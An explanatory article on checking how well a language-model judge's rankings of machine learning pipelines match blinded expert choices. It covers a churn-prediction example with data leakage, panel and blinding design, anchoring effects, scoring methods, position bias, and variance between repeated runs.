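# Agreement Between Language Model Rankings of Machine Learning Pipelines and Blinded Expert Choices

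## What is compared when a language model and experts rank machine learning pipelines

A machine learning pipeline is the full series of steps that turns raw data into predictions: cleaning the data, building features (the input columns a model learns from), training a model, and testing it on data not used in training. Most tasks can be done with many different pipelines, and a large language model can help choose among them by reading the proposed pipelines and ranking them. One common way to check its ranking is to show human experts the same proposals, without saying where each came from, and count how often the language model's first choice matches theirs.

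A *candidate pipeline* is one complete proposed solution to a task, from data preparation through model and training to validation. It may be a plan, working code or a written report. *MLExpert* (2026), which describes a language-model agent for machine learning engineering, uses nearly the same definition. An *LLM judge* is a large language model that scores, compares or ranks candidates, and its *top choice* is the candidate it ranks first. An expert's choice is *blinded* when the expert does not know who or what produced a candidate, or how the judge ranked it. *Top-choice agreement* is the share of tasks on which the judge's top choice is the one the experts chose. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether "the experts" means one person, the majority of a panel or any member of it.

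### Five candidates for one table

A telephone company wants to predict which customers are about to leave, or "churn". Data scientists often practise this task on a sample table from IBM, which Roy (2026) audited in detail in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*. The table has 21 columns and covers 7,043 customers of a fictional operator, 26.5% of whom left. Suppose there are five candidate pipelines for this task.

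| Candidate | Features | Model | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All customer columns | Logistic regression | Splits off a fifth of the customers for testing, then oversamples churners in the rest |
| B | All customer columns | Gradient boosting | Oversamples churners in the whole table, then splits off a fifth for testing |
| C | All columns except total charges | Random forest with class weights | Five-fold cross-validation |
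| D | All customer columns | Gradient boosting with class weights | Splits first, then sets the decision threshold by the cost of errors on separate validation rows |
| E | All columns plus 60 hand-made ratios | Blend of six models | Five-fold cross-validation |

Logistic regression is a simple weighted sum of the inputs, while gradient boosting and random forests combine many decision trees. Oversampling deals with the shortage of churners by adding artificial ones, while class weights make mistakes on the real ones count for more. Five-fold cross-validation trains the model five times and tests it on a different fifth of the customers each time.

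Candidate B has a serious fault: it oversamples before the data are split, which leaks information from the test set into training. *Held-out data* are rows that a pipeline may not use in any learning step, so that the score on them estimates performance on new customers. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, defines a safe pipeline as one that builds every learned transformation and the predictor from the training rows, then applies them to the test rows without updating anything. The usual oversampling method, SMOTE, creates artificial churners by interpolating between similar real churners, some of whom later land in the test set. Roy found that about 36% of the artificial training rows were interpolations of test customers.

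The leak makes B look like the clear winner. Roy scored models by F1 on the churn class, which combines the share of flagged customers who leave with the share of leavers the model flags. Gradient boosting averaged 0.86 when the oversampling came before the split, but only 0.63 when it came after. Logistic regression, done properly as in candidate A, also averaged 0.63.

Some of that jump probably comes from the changed mix of customers in the test set rather than from leaked information. Oversampling the whole table also raises churners to half of the test set, and a higher share of churners raises F1 even if the model stays the same. For example, a model that catches 75% of churners and wrongly flags 23% of other customers gets an F1 of 0.63 on the real customer mix and 0.76 when half the customers are churners. The company would not see an F1 of 0.86 on its own customers.

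Some breaches of the rule do less damage. When Roy kept the faulty order of steps but replaced oversampling with class weights, average F1 was 0.572, against 0.570 for the clean version. Sharma ran 600 comparisons on eight datasets, each between a leaking pipeline and a safe one on the same split, and measured the change in ROC-AUC, a score for how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Replacing categories with their average outcome, computed on the full table, added 2.4 percentage points. Selecting features using the test labels added 1.9, and letting copies of test rows into training added 1.5. Rescaling columns or filling in missing values on the full table changed almost nothing on average. These were small tabular tasks with random splits, and Sharma does not extend the result to data ordered in time. Still, anyone who judges pipelines by reading them has to notice a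 leak and estimate how much it matters.

Data leakage is hard to notice. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025), which describes a tool for finding leaks in data science notebooks, distinguishes between training on test rows, preprocessing training and test rows together, and repeatedly evaluating on the same test set. The last of these involves no single faulty line of code. *EvoRank* (2026), which describes a system that evolves search-ranking pipelines, reports that its developers hit three leakage bugs, each subtler than the one before, while building one candidate by hand.

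### Why anyone ranks pipelines by reading them

For the churn table, the obvious choice is to run all five candidates. Roy trained 1,200 models for the main experiment on a hosted notebook with one modest graphics processor (GPU). Larger tasks can take much longer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, say a single run can take up to nine hours on MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 competitions from the data science site Kaggle. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, note that testing one agent there, with three 24-hour attempts per competition, takes thousands of GPU hours. At one GPU per attempt, the total is 5,400 GPU hours.

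Running the candidates does not always settle the choice either, because validation scores are noisy. Brilliantov and colleagues let an agent make a series of independent attempts at each task and submit the one with the best validation score. On the scale of human competitors, the submissions scored 6.8 percentile points below the attempts that would have scored best on the hidden test. The gap fell to 1.9 points when the agent worked in a single long session and reused its own validation code. Part of the gap is due to chance, which reading code cannot remove. But a reader can spot a flawed validation scheme in the code, and such a flaw can distort the validation score that a developer would otherwise trust.

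Some qualities have no agreed numerical measure. Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Measuring Data Science Automation*, list activities such as defining the business problem, judging a dataset's potential value and building a meaningful story from the results. They found that existing tests of AI systems concentrate on work with a fixed goal and include little exploration, and that several score answers against one human-made solution even though the task has no single right answer. A company choosing among the churn candidates faces similar questions, such as whether the marketing team will understand candidate E's output and who will maintain its 60 ratios after the author leaves.

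The volume of output also makes expert review difficult. *MLEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that can take up to 500 search steps on one task within twelve hours. At ten minutes per step, a reviewer would need more than 80 hours to check the results of all 500. Ordinary software development already has a similar problem. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output of code changes with AI. The load on each reviewer doubled, automated review overtook human review in coverage, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, so the study does not show that quality fell.

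### Three standards for a judge

An LLM judge may be asked to find the pipeline experts prefer, the one that performs best when run, or the one that is soundest on wider grounds such as leakage, cost and ease of maintenance. The best of the five churn candidates can differ between these standards, so whether the judge ranked them well depends on which standard is used.

Top-choice agreement uses **expert preference** as its standard. The usual argument for this standard is that a model can stand in for a person if it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. The argument goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare chatbot answers to the 80 questions in the MT-bench test set. Excluding ties, the language model GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85% of votes, and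 two humans agreed with each other on 81%.

The comparison between LLM judges and people spread quickly. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) treats agreement with human annotators as the most important test of an LLM judge, because these judges were originally meant to replace the annotators. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that agreement between its judges and humans was comparable to agreement among its five experts, and takes this as support for using the judges at scale. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) applies the same argument to AI-written research reports. In *DSArena* (2026), both people and LLM judges vote blind between data analyses.

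The 2023 figures are weaker evidence about pipelines than their fame suggests. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time in the first round, and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with people also rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the quality gap between the two chatbots widened, so a set of easy pairs produces a high figure. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that people's 83% agreement on MT-bench corresponds to 0.478 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The people were choosing between two chatbot answers, which is much less work than reading five pipelines.

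Experts may also disagree because they want different things from a pipeline, in which case there is no single correct choice for the judge to match. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a paper on judges of software, calls it the "ground-truth illusion" to average conflicting ratings and treat the result as the one right answer. If two churn experts pick the simple candidate A and three pick the cost-conscious D, the majority choice is D, but it would be odd to call A's supporters mistaken.

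**Measured performance** is the score a pipeline gets on held-out data. Measuring it requires no expert panel, and it would quickly expose candidate B, whose advantage disappears on customers that no step of the pipeline has touched. The metric must be fixed in advance, and the choice can decide the winner. Roy calculated the cost of errors, assuming that each missed leaver lost the company 24 months of charges and each retention offer cost $50. For a gradient boosting model much like candidate D, the threshold with the best F1 (0.63) cost $213,283 on 1,409 test customers. A far lower threshold, which sent offers to many more people, cut the cost to $59,300 but lowered F1 to 0.52. The calculation generously assumes that every leaver who gets an offer stays. Even so, a company that ranked its candidates by F1 could reject the one that would save it the most money.

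A judge that only reads the candidates has to predict these scores. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues found that the better of two language models picked the stronger of two pipelines 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

**Soundness on wider grounds** covers what a careful reviewer would object to regardless of the score. Candidate B fails because of leakage. Candidate E may score well but still be hard to maintain. Candidate C has the merit of dropping the total charges column, which is almost exactly the monthly charge multiplied by the months of service. Roy found that dropping it reduced accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. This standard is the hardest of the three to define, because someone has to decide which grounds count and how much.

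Automated machine learning (AutoML) software builds pipelines with little human help, and newer versions use language models to make the decisions. Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 such systems in *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*. All 23 relied on the final task score as the main test, and none gave individual decisions a structured score. Only one assessed fairness, and none assessed robustness to noisy or shifted data.

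They propose an "evaluation agent" that reads an AutoML system's logs, code and models without interfering in the run. It rates each decision from 0 to 100 on five criteria: suitability for the data and task, consistency with earlier decisions, completeness, reasonable use of computing resources, and risks such as leakage. Other parts of the agent check the stated reasoning against the logs, test the finished model for properties such as robustness and fairness, and re-run later stages with a different decision to see what changes. The agent would mark down candidate B's oversampling step even if the final F1 looked good.

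To test the decision ratings, the team planted 75 faults among 125 pipeline decisions on five datasets. The agent caught 68 of the faults and wrongly flagged 5 of the 50 sound decisions, for an F1 of 0.919. Three of the seven misses were subtle encoding errors on one credit dataset. In the re-run experiment, replacing one decision with a plausible alternative changed the final score by −4.9% to +8.3%, with an average change of 1.6%, so many decisions that a reviewer might dispute had little effect on the result.

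Du and colleagues describe the evaluation agent as an LLM judge, but the version they tested used hand-written rules with simulated noise and made no live calls to a language model. Its F1 of 0.919 is therefore not evidence that a language model can spot bad decisions. Du and colleagues also chose the faults themselves, and the average F1 over 500 repetitions was a little lower, at 0.895. For now, the framework offers a way to write down the soundness standard for each decision, so that an LLM judge and a panel of experts could both apply it to the same pipeline.

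## Running a blinded comparison with human experts

### Tasks and candidates

A comparison on one customer churn table cannot show how well an LLM judge matches experts in general, because a judge that does well on small customer tables may do badly on images or time series. The comparison therefore needs a random sample of the tasks the judge will work on, with some of each kind if the kinds differ a lot. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in chatbots, had humans check a random 5% of one model's answers, spread across the study's subject domains.

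Results from samples picked for another purpose do not generalise. *LLM-REVal* (2025), a study of language models as reviewers of scientific papers, took the 15 matched pairs in which the model's scores most favoured the machine-written paper over the human one. Human annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7% of their judgements and the machine-written one in 33.3%. This casts doubt on the model's most lopsided verdicts, but it does not show how often the model agrees with people on ordinary pairs. A sample can also change during the study. If the organiser drops tasks that experts found too long to read, the remaining ones are probably easier.

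The organiser also has to decide how many candidates to offer per task and how close they should be in quality. Obviously bad candidates inflate agreement. Suppose three of five candidates crash when they load the data, and the judge and an expert both discard them and pick at random between the other two. They will agree half the time without sharing any view of what makes a good pipeline. With five equally plausible candidates, random picks would agree on only a fifth of tasks.

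The safest source of candidates is whatever the judge will face in practice, such as an agent's shortlist, with bad candidates in their usual proportion. The organiser can then report agreement separately for tasks with a clear winner and for close calls. If nearly all the agreement comes from tasks with a clear winner, the overall figure is little evidence of agreement on the decisions a company would want help with.

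Experts and LLM judges can also agree on the best option but disagree about the rest of the ranking. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), LLM judges and medical specialists generally agreed on which AI model performed best, but not on how to order the others. Even the two judges closest to the specialists, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, had average correlations with them of only 0.467 and 0.267, where 1 is a perfect match.

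### The panel

Ranking pipelines takes knowledge of both the methods and the field the data come from. A machine learning engineer should notice that candidate B oversamples too early. Someone who has worked for a telephone company is more likely to know whether staff fill in a column only after a customer leaves, which would make it useless for prediction.

The choice of panel can determine whether an LLM judge appears to agree with humans. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. Across four aspects of quality, the judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the average of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the average of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the other four, so they were not random, but they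 depended on the article being summarised and hardly at all on which system had written the summary. Narayanan does not settle which panel was right, and the two worked under somewhat different procedures. But the crowdworkers' ratings show that a panel can be consistent and still measure something other than what the organiser intended.

A published agreement figure should come with the experts' credentials, including their experience in the field of each task. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that inspect factory products, checked its LLM judge with five experts who were "primarily machine learning researchers". They had human-verified reference answers to help them with the industrial details, but a panel ranking pipelines would have no such answers.

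Organisers should also avoid sitting on their own panels, because they hope for a particular result. Four of the five annotators in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* were among its authors. Pairs that included the outsider agreed at least as well as pairs of authors, which is reassuring, but a single outsider provides only weak evidence.

### Hiding where a pipeline came from

People may rate the same work differently when they know who made it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. Each piece was randomly labeled as written by a junior or senior author, with or without AI. The senior label raised ratings of the code by about 0.15 standard deviations and ratings of the author's competence by about 0.18. The AI label had no detectable effect on either.

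Other groups do penalise AI. Butler and colleagues describe an experiment at a large Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers 9% less competent if they had used AI. The penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves, whereas 97.8% of the Microsoft engineers used it to write code. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which readers gave higher ratings to news articles declared human-written, even where the computer-written versions had scored higher on credibility in a blind test. But in *Know Your Author* (2026), labelling short stories as human or AI-written made no reliable difference.

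A panel of data scientists who use AI every day may thus have little prejudice against it, but the organiser cannot assume so. The name of a particular model may matter too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, by Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), 162 people read a description that matched, overstated or understated a language model's abilities, then worked with the model. Before using it, people who read an overstated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who read an understated one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close, although the description had no effect on the quality of what people produced with the model. The participants were online workers rating a chatbot, so the effect on experts reading code may be smaller.

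Asking experts to ignore such cues is not enough. Butler and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which every programmer looked at the author's picture, but only 2% reported doing so.

Some cues to authorship are easy to remove, such as names, file paths, repository links and the headers that coding tools add. An automatic formatter can give all the code the same layout. Comments are harder, because a model may explain every line while a human author explains almost nothing. Deleting all comments hides this difference, but it also stops the experts from judging the comments, which matter for maintenance.

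Another option is to describe every pipeline using the same template, as the table of churn candidates does. This removes most traces of style, but a careless description can also leave out a pipeline's fault. If the description of candidate B said only "gradient boosting with oversampling", no expert could find the leak. Someone outside the panel should check each description against the code.

The judge should get the same cleaned-up version. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), some AI reviewers gave a paper lower ratings when a statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave five language models pairs of summaries from a single model, but labelled one as the work of an LLM and the other as that of a traditional machine learning system. The labels moved 29% to 51% of the probability in the judges' verdicts towards the option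 they favoured. Even after cleaning, a judge may still favour writing that resembles its own.

To test whether the blinding worked, the organiser can ask experts to guess each candidate's source after they make their final choices. If half of the candidates are human-made and the blinding is perfect, about half of the guesses should be right. *MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar check with medical case reports, measuring which report clinicians preferred and whether they could tell who had written it.

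*Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-generated art, warns that people's ratings of a work and their guesses about its source are linked, whichever question comes first. An expert who likes candidate D may conclude that a person wrote it, so a link between liking and guessing does not prove that beliefs about the source drove the choice. The accuracy of the guesses is a better test, though experts may also guess well because the candidates differ in quality, which anonymising should not remove.

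### Order, information and criteria

Each expert should see the candidates in a different random order. If everyone reads candidate D first and some people favour whatever they read first, their choices will look like consensus. A judge with the same position bias would then seem to share the experts' taste. With five experts and five candidates, the organiser can rotate the order so that each candidate appears once in every position. If the candidate in first position still wins much more than a fifth of the time, order is probably affecting the choices.

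*The Alien Space of Science* used a small but workable design, with ten pairs drawn from AI-written research reports. Five people judged each pair, with the source hidden and the order random. Each participant judged only one pair, using the same criteria as the LLM judge. This kept the work light, but it also means researchers can't track any one person's habits or standards across tasks.

The experts and the judge should also have the same material. A comparison is hard to interpret if the judge reads 2,000 lines of code while the experts read a one-page summary, or if only the experts can open the data. The clinical study gave its LLM judges the same head-to-head task as the specialists. In *DSArena*, the judges record reasons for each vote, which can help explain disagreements.

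It is difficult to decide whether to show validation scores. A developer would normally see them, so hiding them makes the task less realistic. But if the churn candidates came with their scores, candidate B's inflated F1 of 0.86 could lead both the judge and the experts to the same wrong choice. Their agreement would then show only that both had read the same number. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) finds that ratings from an earlier evaluation compromise a language model judge's independence. Unlike an arbitrary earlier rating, a validation score is real evidence about a pipeline, so a good reviewer should give it some weight. One solution is to have the experts and the judge choose first without the scores and then again with them. Comparing their agreement in the two rounds shows how much of it depends on the scores.

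Everyone also needs to answer the same question. "Which pipeline will have the highest F1 on new customers?" and "Which one would you put into use?" can have different answers, as candidates D and E show. Worked examples help people apply the criteria consistently. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) gave its essay graders a comprehension check and two example essays with suggested scores and reasons. But examples also reflect the organiser's taste, so if the experts and the judge study the same ones, some of their later agreement may come from that training.

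Experts will sometimes see no difference between candidates. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), independent annotators marked some pairs of texts as ties even though both scoring methods under test had produced a clear winner. If the form does not allow ties, experts have to pick arbitrarily in such cases, which adds noise to the agreement figure. An organiser who allows ties has to give the judge the same option and decide in advance how to count them. Many ties may mean that the candidates are too similar or the criteria too vague.

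"None is acceptable" is a useful separate option. If all five candidates leaked test data, experts forced to choose would pick a favourite that none of them would put into use. A judge that picked the same favourite would get full credit, even though the right advice was to start again.

### Independent choices

Experts should record their choices before they discuss the task or see anyone else's answer. In the data Narayanan analysed, the three experts rated the summaries twice, and could see each other's first scores in the second round. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the rise may come from experts correcting slips, and some from experts giving way to the others. Because the second figure combines both effects, an organiser who wants a discussion should keep the original choices and measure expert–expert agreement from them.

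Payment can have a similar effect. The essay graders in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* were more likely to earn a bonus if their scores resembled those of other graders. This encourages care, but it also rewards graders for guessing the common opinion and hiding their own when it differs, so a flat fee is safer for a pipeline panel.

The experts should not see the judge's verdict either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for choosing LLM judges in which, at the last stage, experts grade independently without seeing the judge's scores. The team has not yet carried out this stage.

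### Approving a verdict that the expert can see

Many teams save effort by asking experts whether they agree with judgments the LLM judge has already made. RobustMAD validated its LLM judge this way. GPT-5 had scored AI answers to inspection questions on four qualities and overall, using a scale from 1 to 5. For a random sample of 370 questions, five experts saw the reference answer, the AI's answer, GPT-5's score and its explanation. They marked whether they agreed and gave a reason if they did not. The approval rate was 93.8%.

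Arunan and colleagues did not have the experts score blind, though they accept that blind scoring best limits *anchoring*, the influence of a number or opinion on people who see it before forming their own. Blind scoring would have required five related scores for every answer, which they considered too tiring over hundreds of repetitive questions, and a smaller sample might not have been useful. To reduce anchoring, they chose experts who had not helped to check the benchmark's questions and reference answers. This stops people from defending their own earlier work, but all five experts still saw GPT-5's score before giving their opinion.

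Their argument is weaker for pipelines. A blinded panel only has to make one choice per task, and the experts have to read the candidates either way for their approval to be meaningful.

Approval is also an easier test than choosing, even without anchoring. An expert who would have given an answer a 3 may accept a 4 as reasonable, and an expert who would have chosen candidate A may accept a judge's verdict for D because D is a decent pipeline. The second case counts as agreement in the approval rate but as disagreement in top-choice agreement. The 93.8% should not be compared with figures from blind comparisons.

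In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much visible suggestions change the labels people choose. They had 410 online workers label excerpts from community conversations by theme, some unaided and some with GPT-4's suggestions on the screen. Majorities of five unaided workers chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels. With the suggestions visible, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. GPT-4's F1 score, measured against the workers' labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels had not changed. The task was subjective and the workers were not specialists, so the shift may be larger than it would be for an expert panel.

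Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The effect was milder in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. The AI improved their accuracy overall, so following it was often sensible. But a validation study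 has to measure what the experts would have said without the judge, and even helpful influence makes agreement look higher than it was.

Showing the judge's reasons may not help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently make people less likely to accept automated advice and sometimes increase their trust in wrong advice.

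A model's output does not always influence the experts who see it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report did not differ detectably from the notes of doctors who had not. But those doctors saw the patients themselves and wrote their own notes, which is closer to making an independent choice than to approving a verdict.

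A team that can only ask experts to approve or reject the judge's first choices can still measure the problem by replacing that choice with another candidate on a random share of tasks and recording how often the experts approve the replacement. If they approve 80% of the replacements, a 94% approval rate for the judge's actual choices is weak evidence that the experts would have chosen the same pipelines.

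## Getting a stable ranking from the language model

The organiser also needs a ranking from the LLM judge, but the judge can pick different winners from the same five candidates depending on how the organiser asks and which candidate comes first. Sometimes the winner changes when the organiser runs the same prompt again.

### Scoring, comparing or listing

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) names three forms of judging: pointwise, pairwise and listwise. **Pointwise** judging scores one candidate at a time. For the churn table, the prompt might read:

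> Here are a prediction task and one proposed pipeline. Rate from 0 to 100 how suitable the pipeline is for use on new customers. Reply with a single number.

The organiser then sorts the candidates by score. Five candidates take five calls to the model, and their order cannot affect the scores because each call includes only one candidate. But the scores are comparable only if the model applies the same standard in every call, and it often gives several candidates the same score.

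**Pairwise** judging compares two candidates at a time:

> Here are a prediction task and two proposed pipelines, X and Y. Which would you put into use for new customers? Reply X, Y or EQUAL.

Five candidates make ten pairs, or 20 calls if the model judges each pair in both orders. The simplest way to combine the results is to count wins, with a tie as half a win. This works well if the model compares every pair equally often. Otherwise, a candidate can collect more wins because it was compared more often with weak candidates.

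The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. It gives each candidate *i* a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ)).

Software then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. A candidate whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's should win 73% of their comparisons. *DIAL* (2026) notes that the model can also include a term for display order. This term is a constant added to the strength of whichever candidate the judge sees first, and it keeps the judge's preference for a position from distorting the estimated strengths of the pipelines.

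Elo ratings, best known from chess, use the same curve but change after every comparison. The expected result for candidate *i* is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)),

and its new rating is Rᵢ + K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. If two candidates start at 1500 and K is 32, the winner moves to 1516 and the loser to 1484. The final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, which is a drawback when all the candidates are available from the start. For five fixed candidates, win counts or Bradley–Terry are the better choice.

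Elo is more useful when there are too many pairs to compare them all. *AutoSG* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes solvers for optimisation problems in which every test is slow. Testing one solver for antenna design can take 75 hours of simulation, so an LLM judge compares the candidate solvers' code without running it. K starts at 192 and shrinks as a solver plays more matches. Every solver first plays a minimum number of matches. The system then favours pairs with similar ratings and skips pairs that are clearly unequal. The finished solvers outperformed human-designed ones, but that comparison alone does not show that the judge picked the best candidates.

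**Listwise** judging ranks all the candidates at once:

> Here are a prediction task and five proposed pipelines, numbered 1 to 5. Rank them from best to worst for use on new customers. Reply with the five numbers in order.

Ranking all the candidates together takes one call and most closely resembles what the experts do. However, the judge may have to read thousands of lines of code at once, and a candidate's position in the input list can affect its rank.

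### Why a good overall correlation can hide poor choices

Developers often check pointwise scores by correlating them with a reference score across a dataset. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether a judge that passes this check can also pick the best of several candidates. Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference quality scores that came with the data.

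The overall correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept. Among answers to the same prompt, it was only 0.27. GPT-5 gave its highest score to the best answer 31.6% of the time, with ties broken at random, compared with 25% for guessing. Landesberg also calculated *recovery*, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best answer − quality of random choice).

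Recovery was 21.0%, so if a random answer were worth 0.70 on average and the best one 0.80, the judge's choice would be worth about 0.72.

The overall correlation was higher because it also measures how well the judge predicts which prompts get good answers. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's. A judge could give all five churn pipelines about 80 and all five pipelines for a much harder task about 40. If their measured performance differs in the same way, the overall correlation will be high even when the judge orders the pipelines within each task at random. Rescaling the scores cannot improve the ranking within a task, because it leaves the order unchanged.

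Ties made the choice even harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score.

Candidates that are easy to tell apart can hide these problems. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the similar answers. Recovery also varied by judge, from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2 on a shared sample of 500 prompts. For all five judges tested on that sample, the overall correlation was higher than the correlation within prompts.

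Explicit pairwise judging did much better than pointwise scoring in a test of choosing the better answer from each of 7,000 pairs. It reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the pointwise scores had tied but the reference scores differed, the pairwise verdicts were right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore distinguish many answers that it had scored equally. The 7,000 pairs included 500 very easy ones, which raised the overall recovery figures.

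Pairwise judging lost its advantage when the judges had to choose among four answers by comparing every pair. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% of the possible gain with pointwise scores but 12.3% with pairwise verdicts. On only 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with pointwise scores and 68.6% with pairwise verdicts. Pairwise judging also used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). An organiser with five pipelines per task cannot assume that pairwise judging will work better, and should try both methods on pilot tasks outside the study.

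Scoring each candidate several times and averaging the results also reduces ties. In a 500-prompt pilot, averaging five scores cut the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the broken ties did not lead to better choices.

### Position bias

To measure position bias, the organiser shows the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. If the judge picks candidate D both times, the verdict does not depend on the order. If it picks whichever candidate came first both times, the verdict has reversed. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, also count pairs on which the judge finds a winner in one order and a tie in the other. Suppose six of the ten churn pairs have the same winner in both orders, two reverse, one is a tie in one order only and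 one is a tie in both. The strict reversal rate is then 20%, and the total disagreement between orders is 30%.

Zarei and colleagues had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The summaries were similar in length and content, so the choice between them was probably often close.

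The favoured position was usually the one next to the article. When the article came after the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary was placed second, in both orders, 3.6 times as often as it chose whichever was placed first. When the article came before the summaries, it chose the first-placed summary in both orders 52 times as often as the second-placed one. In a pipeline study, moving the task description from the top of the prompt to the bottom could therefore change which candidate the position bias favours.

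Studies that use different prompts and material can find opposite position biases in the same model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, found that it chose the second position in both orders 273 times and the first position in both orders 27 times. A published figure for a judge's position bias is therefore a poor guide to its bias when ranking pipelines.

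Reversed verdicts also tend to be less accurate. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs with a known correct answer. The judges' original verdicts were right on 60–69% of the pairs where the verdict did not reverse, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where it did, which is about chance. Counting a reversal as a tie therefore loses little information.

Allowing ties and asking the model to reflect before its verdict together cut total disagreement between orders by 44% to 65% in tests by Zarei and colleagues. Verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped rarely formed a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. At most 1.7% of the usable sets of three contained a cycle, though in the worst cases only 117 to 161 of 800 sets were usable.

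In listwise judging, the organiser can rotate the candidates through the positions, as with the experts, and average the ranks. Order can also affect pointwise judging, because the prompt may list several criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed order with a balanced mix of orders. Even for the least biased judge, the top choice differed between the two in 21% to 38% of cases.

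### Running the same judge again

Language models pick words partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. In a study of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated runs to the researchers' choice of temperature, depending on which model did the scoring. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation, but models that run on a provider's servers can still give different answers to the same prompt.

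Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured how much a language model's judgments still vary between identical runs when the model version is fixed and the temperature is zero. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, in both orders. An identical rerun moved the overall score by about one point out of 100, but it changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. The score moved little because the changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 outcomes that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

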